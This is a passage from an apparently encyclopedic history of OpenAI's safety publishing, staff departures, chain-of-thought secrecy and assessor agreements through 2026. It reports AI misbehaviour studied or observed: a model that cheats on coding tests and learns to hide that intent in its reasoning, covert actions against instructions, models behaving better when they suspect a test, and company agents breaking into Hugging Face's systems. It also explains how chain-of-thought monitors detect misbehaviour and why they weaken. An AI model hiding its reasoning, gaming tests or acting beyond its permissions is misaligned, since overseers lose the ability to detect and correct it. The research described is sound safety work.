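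Toner accused Altman of going much further. In 2024 podcast remarks quoted by Hetzner, she said that after the paper appeared he lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. She said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him, and that his reaction to the paper further damaged its trust in him. Her main complaint was that he kept information from the board, and she testified about this in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she told the jury that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

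A university centre published the paper, so OpenAI had no power to block it, and it was policy research rather than alignment research. But newspapers reported the dispute within weeks, so OpenAI's staff could read that a director had been reprimanded over a scholarly paper that compared the company unfavourably with a rival. This might have discouraged some of them from publishing, though no employee who later explained why they left is known to have mentioned it.

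### Brundage and his team

Miles Brundage, who announced his departure from OpenAI on 23 October 2024, gave the clearest first-hand account of publication review. He had worked there for more than six years, first as a researcher, then as head of policy research, and finally as adviser to the executives on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. His teams started the programme in which outsiders try to make OpenAI's models misbehave, and led the work on the company's first system cards.

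In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought some publishing constraints were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, though he had not always agreed with the company's position. But he concluded that for him "the constraints have become too much".

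This is good evidence that review was a real burden, because he knew the rules from both sides and was not hostile to the company. He praised OpenAI, encouraged people to work there, particularly on safety, and thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on a draft. Having executives comment on the draft may also have softened what he wrote.

But review was only one of several reasons he left. He didn't have time to do some of the research he thought important. He wanted to be less biased, and he wanted others to see him as impartial, because people often dismissed industry warnings about rapid progress as hype. He also felt he had done much of what he had joined OpenAI to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

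He researched policy, including the regulation of advanced AI, its economic effects, and control over the supply of computing hardware. He thought working outside a company was better more often for policy research than for safety and security work. A paper recommending regulation can embarrass the company that employs its author or contradict its lobbyists, while a proof about debate rarely does either. His experience is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI treated alignment theory.

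OpenAI said that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale", according to Meyer. It also offered him funding, API credits and early access to models. Brundage wrote that the company had assured him this support would not depend on letting it review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because he feared compromising his independence.

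Meyer suggested another motive for Brundage's departure. OpenAI had hired senior policy and lobbying staff whose work overlapped with Brundage's, and his job had narrowed from present-day governance and testing methods to the arrival of AGI. Losing his economists to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. Meyer offered this as a guess, and Brundage did not mention it, but if it is right, Brundage left partly over priorities.

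The company was also breaking up his team, AGI Readiness. The economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI spread the rest of the staff across other teams. Some projects went to a new group called Mission Alignment.

Two of Brundage's colleagues left soon afterwards. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in November. He told colleagues that he still had many unanswered questions about the past twelve months, which had made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He had gradually come to see how hard it was to contribute to the part of the mission about making AGI "go well". The trade site Data Center Dynamics reported that he also wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision.

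Ngo worked more on alignment theory than Brundage did. He had co-written *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a conceptual paper, and planned to keep working on governance and alignment, mostly independently. The parts of his message that Transformer and Data Center Dynamics quote contain no complaint about publishing. He had lost confidence in the company, and a looser review policy would probably not have kept him there.

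Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left late in 2024 after nearly three and a half years. In a farewell message to colleagues, she said she was glad that OpenAI had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" she did on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and whether AI systems might be conscious. Her stated reason for leaving was that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could not see a place to continue that work at OpenAI. She also found some of the past year's changes unsettling, and urged her colleagues to "try to say true things even if they are inconvenient", which might be a hint about censorship.

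### The economists

The strongest allegation of blocked research came a year later from the economics team that had once been part of Brundage's group. When Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025, he wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. WIRED reported this, citing people familiar with the situation, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

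Four anonymous people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this was part of why at least two members of the team left, and that Cunningham had concluded it was hard to publish high-quality research there. Cunningham declined to comment, so his complaint is known only through others.

This was economics, not alignment. The research was about matters such as which jobs AI might replace.

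The dispute bears on how OpenAI decides what to publish. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran political operative, according to WIRED's reporting as summarized in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The economists had moved from a policy research team to a department that handles the company's public and political relations. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had described growing influence of this sort over a different kind of research. Gizmodo also noted that the team had recently published a more welcome finding, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

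OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution", because it was also putting the technology into the world. He said people therefore expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" and build solutions as well as point out problems.

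Kwon's argument could justify publishing a study of job losses together with proposals for helping the people affected, but it could also justify waiting, perhaps for years, until the company had proposals it liked. Such a study would not help anyone build a powerful model, so neither danger nor trade secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold it. If WIRED's sources are right, OpenAI was protecting its reputation, which is not among the Charter's reasons for publishing less.

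### Gaps in the testimony

In these accounts, none of the five former employees named a specific alignment paper that OpenAI blocked. Brundage came closest to naming any unpublished paper when he said he hoped that he and OpenAI would "before long" be able to publish one on levels of AI capability. It was a policy paper, and he did not say that anyone was holding it up.

Former staff's silence about suppressed papers is only weak evidence that none exist. Leike could say that his team was short of computing power without revealing anything it had discovered, whereas a researcher who names a suppressed paper and describes its findings may break a confidentiality agreement. Former staff can therefore complain about priorities more safely than about secrecy, and their public statements probably understate how much OpenAI held back. Confidentiality does not prevent all disclosure, however, since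 Aaronson spoke freely about the watermark that OpenAI shelved.

These accounts also leave out the people who stayed. Some may have published without trouble, or may have thought the review process improved their papers. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed this to a preference for working at a more conventional start-up whose commercial prospects made their equity worth millions of dollars. Their support for Altman is therefore hard to read as a judgement on how the company treated research. But people who leave in frustration are not a fair sample either, and nobody has published a survey comparing the two groups.

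| Person | Date | Complaint | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner (director) | October 2023 | Speech restricted: reprimand after publication | AI policy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April–August 2024 | Speech restricted by the exit agreement; publishing discouraged; work not supported | AGI risk and governance |
| Right-to-warn signatories | June 2024 | Speech restricted by confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation | Risk-related concerns in general |
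| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Publishing constrained by review; too little time | AI policy |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Loss of trust in the company; no publishing complaint quoted | AI governance and alignment |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | Work not supported after her team closed | AI policy |
| Tom Cunningham | September 2025 | Work blocked or discouraged, according to WIRED's sources | Economics |

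## Safety publishing and disclosure disputes, September 2024 to December 2026

While some of its staff were leaving over publishing and priorities, OpenAI began to withhold its models' written reasoning. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Users saw only a model-written summary of this reasoning. The full chain of thought can help safety researchers see what a model is trying to do, but it can also help competitors train models to reason the same way.

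### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought well, and the gains were large. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring chains of thought. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, checks the reasoning for signs of deception or other problems. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning and behave as before. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the reasoning in this way. But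 without that training, the reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid it.

That is a fair reason to hide the text from customers but a poor reason to hide it from researchers, who could read an ugly chain of thought without harm. Competition better explains why OpenAI hid it from researchers too. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison, who builds software on language models, was "not at all happy" with the decision. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

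Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave several outside testing organizations direct access to the model's raw chains of thought, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The testers could look for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on a test, which might appear only there.

By November 2026 OpenAI was giving a safety reason for the secrecy it had first attributed partly to competition. Distillation means training one model on another's output. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI treated distillation by hostile parties as a safety issue and stressed protecting exact reasoning traces for "cyber safety". This may well be right, since a copied model need not have the original's safeguards, but the same protection also preserves OpenAI's lead. Sutskever had predicted in 2023 that safety would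 become a stronger reason for secrecy.

### Open weights again

Altman said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2025 that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that a new policy was not its highest priority. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. They were its first language models since GPT-2 whose weights anyone could download.

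OpenAI described the architecture of the gpt-oss models and let users read the models' full chains of thought. It did not release the training data or code, and it kept the weights of its best models private. Researchers could examine the internals of a gpt-oss model or retrain it, which they could not do with o1. They still could not trace a model's faults to its training data, an objection Ben Schmidt had raised about GPT-4.

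OpenAI could not recall the weights of gpt-oss once they were public, so before releasing them it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether an attacker could bring it to "High", one of the danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. They concluded that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below that level.

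Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such experiments. OpenAI instead asked some of them to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the final training process in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

One of the reviewers was METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI checked METR's account of the review before publication. METR (2025) disclosed that its conclusions stayed the same but that it made one "material edit" at OpenAI's request. METR had recommended that OpenAI provide clear criteria for its danger levels, and had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison.

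The cut was small, and METR was free to say that it had made it, but this is one of the few documented cases of OpenAI's review removing something from a safety publication. The missing passage would have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to criticism, without helping anyone build a model.

### Five safety studies

OpenAI continued to publish about safety while keeping its methods private. Its February 2025 document *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* listed system cards for GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and several other products. It also reported that in December 2024 OpenAI had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, and it described the company's efforts to safeguard "high value algorithmic secrets".

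Much of the research that followed was about chains of thought. In 2024 OpenAI had only suspected that training a model's reasoning to look good would make it less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning revealed this less often. They recommended that developers not train chains of thought to look good, even if models perform somewhat worse as a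 result.

In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests of how well models can shape their own reasoning when asked. A model that can do this easily might also be able to write reasoning to influence a monitor. The leading reasoning models did poorly on the tests, which OpenAI found reassuring.

Eight months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and fourteen co-authors published a less reassuring paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). They studied how monitorability changes as developers build more capable models, using two indirect measures. The first was how much a model can work out without writing anything down, since a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. The second was how well the model can control what it does write.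 Better base models and some changes of architecture increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers called these measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The other two studies were about misbehaviour itself. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether training can stop a model from secretly working against its instructions. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI had published in December 2024, teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before acting. The researchers trained models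 with rules against covert action, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those in training. For o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a thirtyfold reduction, but some of it may disappear in ordinary use. The authors cautioned that after training, the models remarked more often that they might be in a test, and that a model behaves better when it believes this.

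Researchers outside OpenAI found that GPT-4o, when trained to write insecure code, also began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the network's internal activity before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gao's group had applied to GPT-4 in 2024, so this line of work from the Superalignment period evidently continued after the team ended. They found a feature linked to a "toxic persona" that strongly influenced the behaviour. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore it.

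All five studies are empirical safety research, and none is alignment theory in the way that debate and amplification were. The closest to conceptual work was a 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, written by people from across the industry. It argued that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable but fragile way to supervise it. Its two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, started it before they joined OpenAI.

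### Disclosures in 2026

In February 2026 journalists reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment, which had taken over some of Miles Brundage's projects in 2024. The company had lost another team focused on the long term, but it made its largest disclosures later in 2026.

In a serious accident in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. It also let researchers from the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR and Redwood published their own report, which revealed much about the scale of the attack and how the agents had behaved.

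Outside testers had usually worked with a model before its release, but these three investigators were reading a company's own records of a failure. They had only six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

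A second review that summer had stricter disclosure terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. Unlike readers of METR's gpt-oss review, who knew that a passage was missing and roughly what it had been about, readers of this summary had no such information.

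In September OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable than earlier ones. Pachocki publicly described chain-of-thought monitorability as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". A company that only wanted to look safe would have had good reason to keep this quiet. The following month OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that produced it, so withholding the model did little to stop them from judging the results. But nobody can check a claim that a model is safe without access to the model or its test records.

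OpenAI made a more surprising disclosure in November, when Pachocki published how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that leading laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets. The measure is log-perplexity. Suppose a model reads n tokens and gives the one that actually comes next a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second, and so on. Then

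L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held out of training. OpenAI associated a recent score of about 0.76 with models that began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. Tools such as chain-of-thought monitoring are expected to work less well at a score of around 0.68 to 0.70, which would be about 50%.

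Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on a limit set by a measure like this one, and on what they must achieve in safety before passing it. He admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. After choosing secrecy with GPT-4, OpenAI published this time, though competitors can learn from the new figures only how good a model is, not how to build it. The figures do not include GPT-4's size or the computing power behind it. Other laboratories cannot easily compare their own models with OpenAI's because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently.

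OpenAI's priorities also seem to have shifted. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new staff, and the rest from existing researchers who moved into the field. Growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. The absolute increase was the largest of any major research area at the company. But without a starting figure, the percentage does not show how large the effort was, and because the measure covers all of safety and alignment, it does not show how much was theory.

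### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The three were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said the misconduct went beyond dealings with one outside group and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

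All three had been close to that year's disclosures. Korbak had helped look for the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability and was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models they could not monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

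Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on supposed new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

Each also gave their own explanation. Korbak said that he had tried to follow the company's existing policies in an unprecedented investigation. Balesni said that board members and senior executives knew about his talks with other organizations, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email, which the executive had given her for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer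 needed it, but that it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter contained three requests:

- that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from it
- that it preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and hold back from developments that would reduce it further
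- that it support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with them

OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. It said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It pointed to its published research on monitorability and to the tests it had released for others to use. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

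The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the three wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be true, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule on confidential information but no settled practice for sharing it with investigators. The written policies and the messages to METR would largely settle the matter, but neither side has published them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

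OpenAI's private statements to the three are also disputed. Korbak wrote that the company gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

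Mowshowitz wrote that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he thought OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for its silence. He recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and the explanation made the company look worse. OpenAI may have been vague in 2026 because it had learned from that episode, because its case was weak, or because employers are usually discreet.

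Whatever the reason for the three dismissals, they may lead other staff to talk less to outsiders, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid doing it. Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on publishing two years earlier without giving examples. The dismissals were public, but their effect on research is no easier to measure.

### An open culture, according to its critics

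The letter is evidence against the view that OpenAI became steadily more closed after GPT-4. The dismissed staff wrote that until the week they were dismissed they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to consult outside experts. They called this part of what had made OpenAI special. They also counted the company's cooperation with outside auditors that summer among "our proudest achievements".

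This praise helped their case by making the dismissals look like a break with OpenAI's own traditions, but other evidence supports the praise. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, while still employed there, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. And 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition asking the government to pace AI development, whereas the few current employees who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 had done so anonymously. Staff in 2026 seem to have felt much freer to speak than staff in 2024, at least until October.

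OpenAI released the November study of monitorability about six weeks after dismissing Korbak, even though the study's conclusion supported his warnings. It lists him among its authors, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

OpenAI was less willing to act on those warnings. The letter had asked it not to go ahead with anything that would further reduce monitorability. That November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its system card reported that chain-of-thought monitoring was less effective on the new model than on GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw no sign that the company had a plan to fix this. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI had promised only to take part in an industry-wide commitment, and no such commitment existed yet.

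### New terms for outside assessors

The first of the three requests produced the clearest results. OpenAI's earlier terms, published in November 2025, let it veto the publication of assessors' work. Its sample contract required assessors to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publication, and treated the output of any unreleased model as confidential. The company said it reviewed such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never made payment depend on the result.

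On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies often ask for the same delay when someone finds a security flaw.

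On 16 November, less than six weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

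| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own platform | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
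| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

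These terms are better for publication than the old ones in at least two cases. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it had editorial control over its report and would disclose which access requests OpenAI had refused. By contrast, METR and Redwood had no right to reveal redactions during the summer monitoring review.

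Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees can now take safety concerns to an outside assessor, but Apollo must tell OpenAI at the start. Few employees are likely to do this after the October dismissals.

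Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. She argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

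OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. OpenAI also risks leaks, since an assessor who works for several AI companies could carry its secrets to another. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argued that no investigation is truly independent if the company can decide much of what the investigators see. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed and had good partners, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise. He also suspected that Goodfire's part amounted to contract work.

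The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. OpenAI's newest and most capable systems are internal before they are released, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm outside the company before customers use it. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but its public report will cover only released models and cannot appear before 2027. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, one of the three bodies to which Korbak, Wang and Balesni had addressed their letter.

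## How far the output of safety research and alignment theory fell

Determining whether OpenAI publishes less safety research than it used to requires two counts, one of all its safety research and one of alignment theory alone. Several people have attempted the first, but nobody appears to have published a yearly count of the second. Outside assessors may soon know a good deal about OpenAI's newest models, but their work will not show whether the company's safety publishing has declined.

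OpenAI's output of safety research as a whole has probably grown since 2020, and the existing figures show no fall. Its output of alignment theory did fall, from about one substantial work a year from 2018 to 2020 to hardly any after that, though the numbers are so small that this result depends heavily on what counts as theory.

### A drop in 2020

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They found about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations, including OpenAI. They included a paper only if concern about such AI had motivated it, so they left out work that someone would probably have done anyway. Their technical safety category covered amplification, the foundations of decision theory, and robustness, so it mixed theory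 with experiments.

The 17 organizations published 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third. Output fell at OpenAI, DeepMind, and university centres at Berkeley and Oxford. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the decline. The pandemic may have contributed, and they had probably not yet found every 2020 paper, since they published their results on 22 December of that year.

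Researchers may also have changed how they published. When Riedel and Deibel counted technical papers from inside and outside the 17 organizations, the total fell only from 92 to 82. When they added blog posts and other web pages, it rose from 125 to 161. But a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and they had collected posts haphazardly, so they did not conclude that research had grown. They also decided not to chart individual organizations over time because they were too unsure of the data.

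All this happened more than two years before OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details, and universities with no trade secrets to protect had the same drop. A similar dip after 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of secrecy.

### OpenAI's papers since 2020

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open index of academic research, and the rest from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

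For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper. On this measure, OpenAI published 64 papers on all generative AI subjects in just over five years, or about 12 a year. Google DeepMind published 969 and Anthropic 62. OpenAI's 64 include its safety papers, so it averaged at most about 12 of those a year. Judging by the order in which Strauss and colleagues chart the five companies, OpenAI seems to have ranked fourth in number of safety papers, ahead of only Meta.

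The ranking by citations is very different. Among the companies, only Anthropic had more citations for its safety work than OpenAI. OpenAI's papers on all subjects averaged 278 citations each, compared with 72 for DeepMind's. These figures understate OpenAI's influence because the data omit the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Adding it would raise the company's total from about 17,700 citations to about 30,700.

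Strauss and colleagues mainly describe the trend for the five companies combined. Papers on alignment and on testing models became much more common, while the companies paid less attention to bias and consistently did little on what happens after a model's release. They wrote that some of OpenAI's early work had addressed the effects of released models, but that the company's focus had since moved towards existential risks and profitable uses. This is a change of subject within safety research and does not suggest that there was less of it.

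They also found some evidence that the number of AI papers of every kind fell between 2023 and 2024. The decline was steepest at DeepMind, which may have been holding research back for competitive reasons. They named Microsoft and three universities as other notable cases, but not OpenAI.

The method has several weaknesses. The word "evaluation" covers tests of how well models perform as well as tests of how safe they are. The alignment category includes both making models helpful to users and preventing deception, so InstructGPT and debate would both belong in it. None of the eight categories is for theory. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, so OpenAI's long one for GPT-4 was not counted, while a short post about a research result on the company's website could count as a whole paper.

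In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more narrowly for papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, for certain words in titles. From arXiv they kept only papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies.

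The review covered 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each one in a single category. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness for 10 and safety evaluations for 9. No other category had more than three. None of the papers studied the risks of AI systems interacting with each other or ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned.

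These totals combine the three companies, but they limit how many of the papers could be OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, so OpenAI and DeepMind together wrote no more than seven. Only two papers were on "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. DeepMind wrote one of them, so OpenAI wrote at most one in 31 months. The human-feedback category includes debate and amplification as well as the RLHF behind commercial chatbots, so its size doesn't show how much theory the companies published.

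The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of faulty code. Delaney and his co-authors finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024, but it still gives the number of interpretability papers as 17 in one place and 19 in another. The 17 is probably left over from the first version.

Even the corrected list is incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy complained that the study had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. He named three missing papers and several others that would qualify under a looser definition. He also thought the human-feedback category included "basically any post-training paper mentioning 'align'-ing anything".

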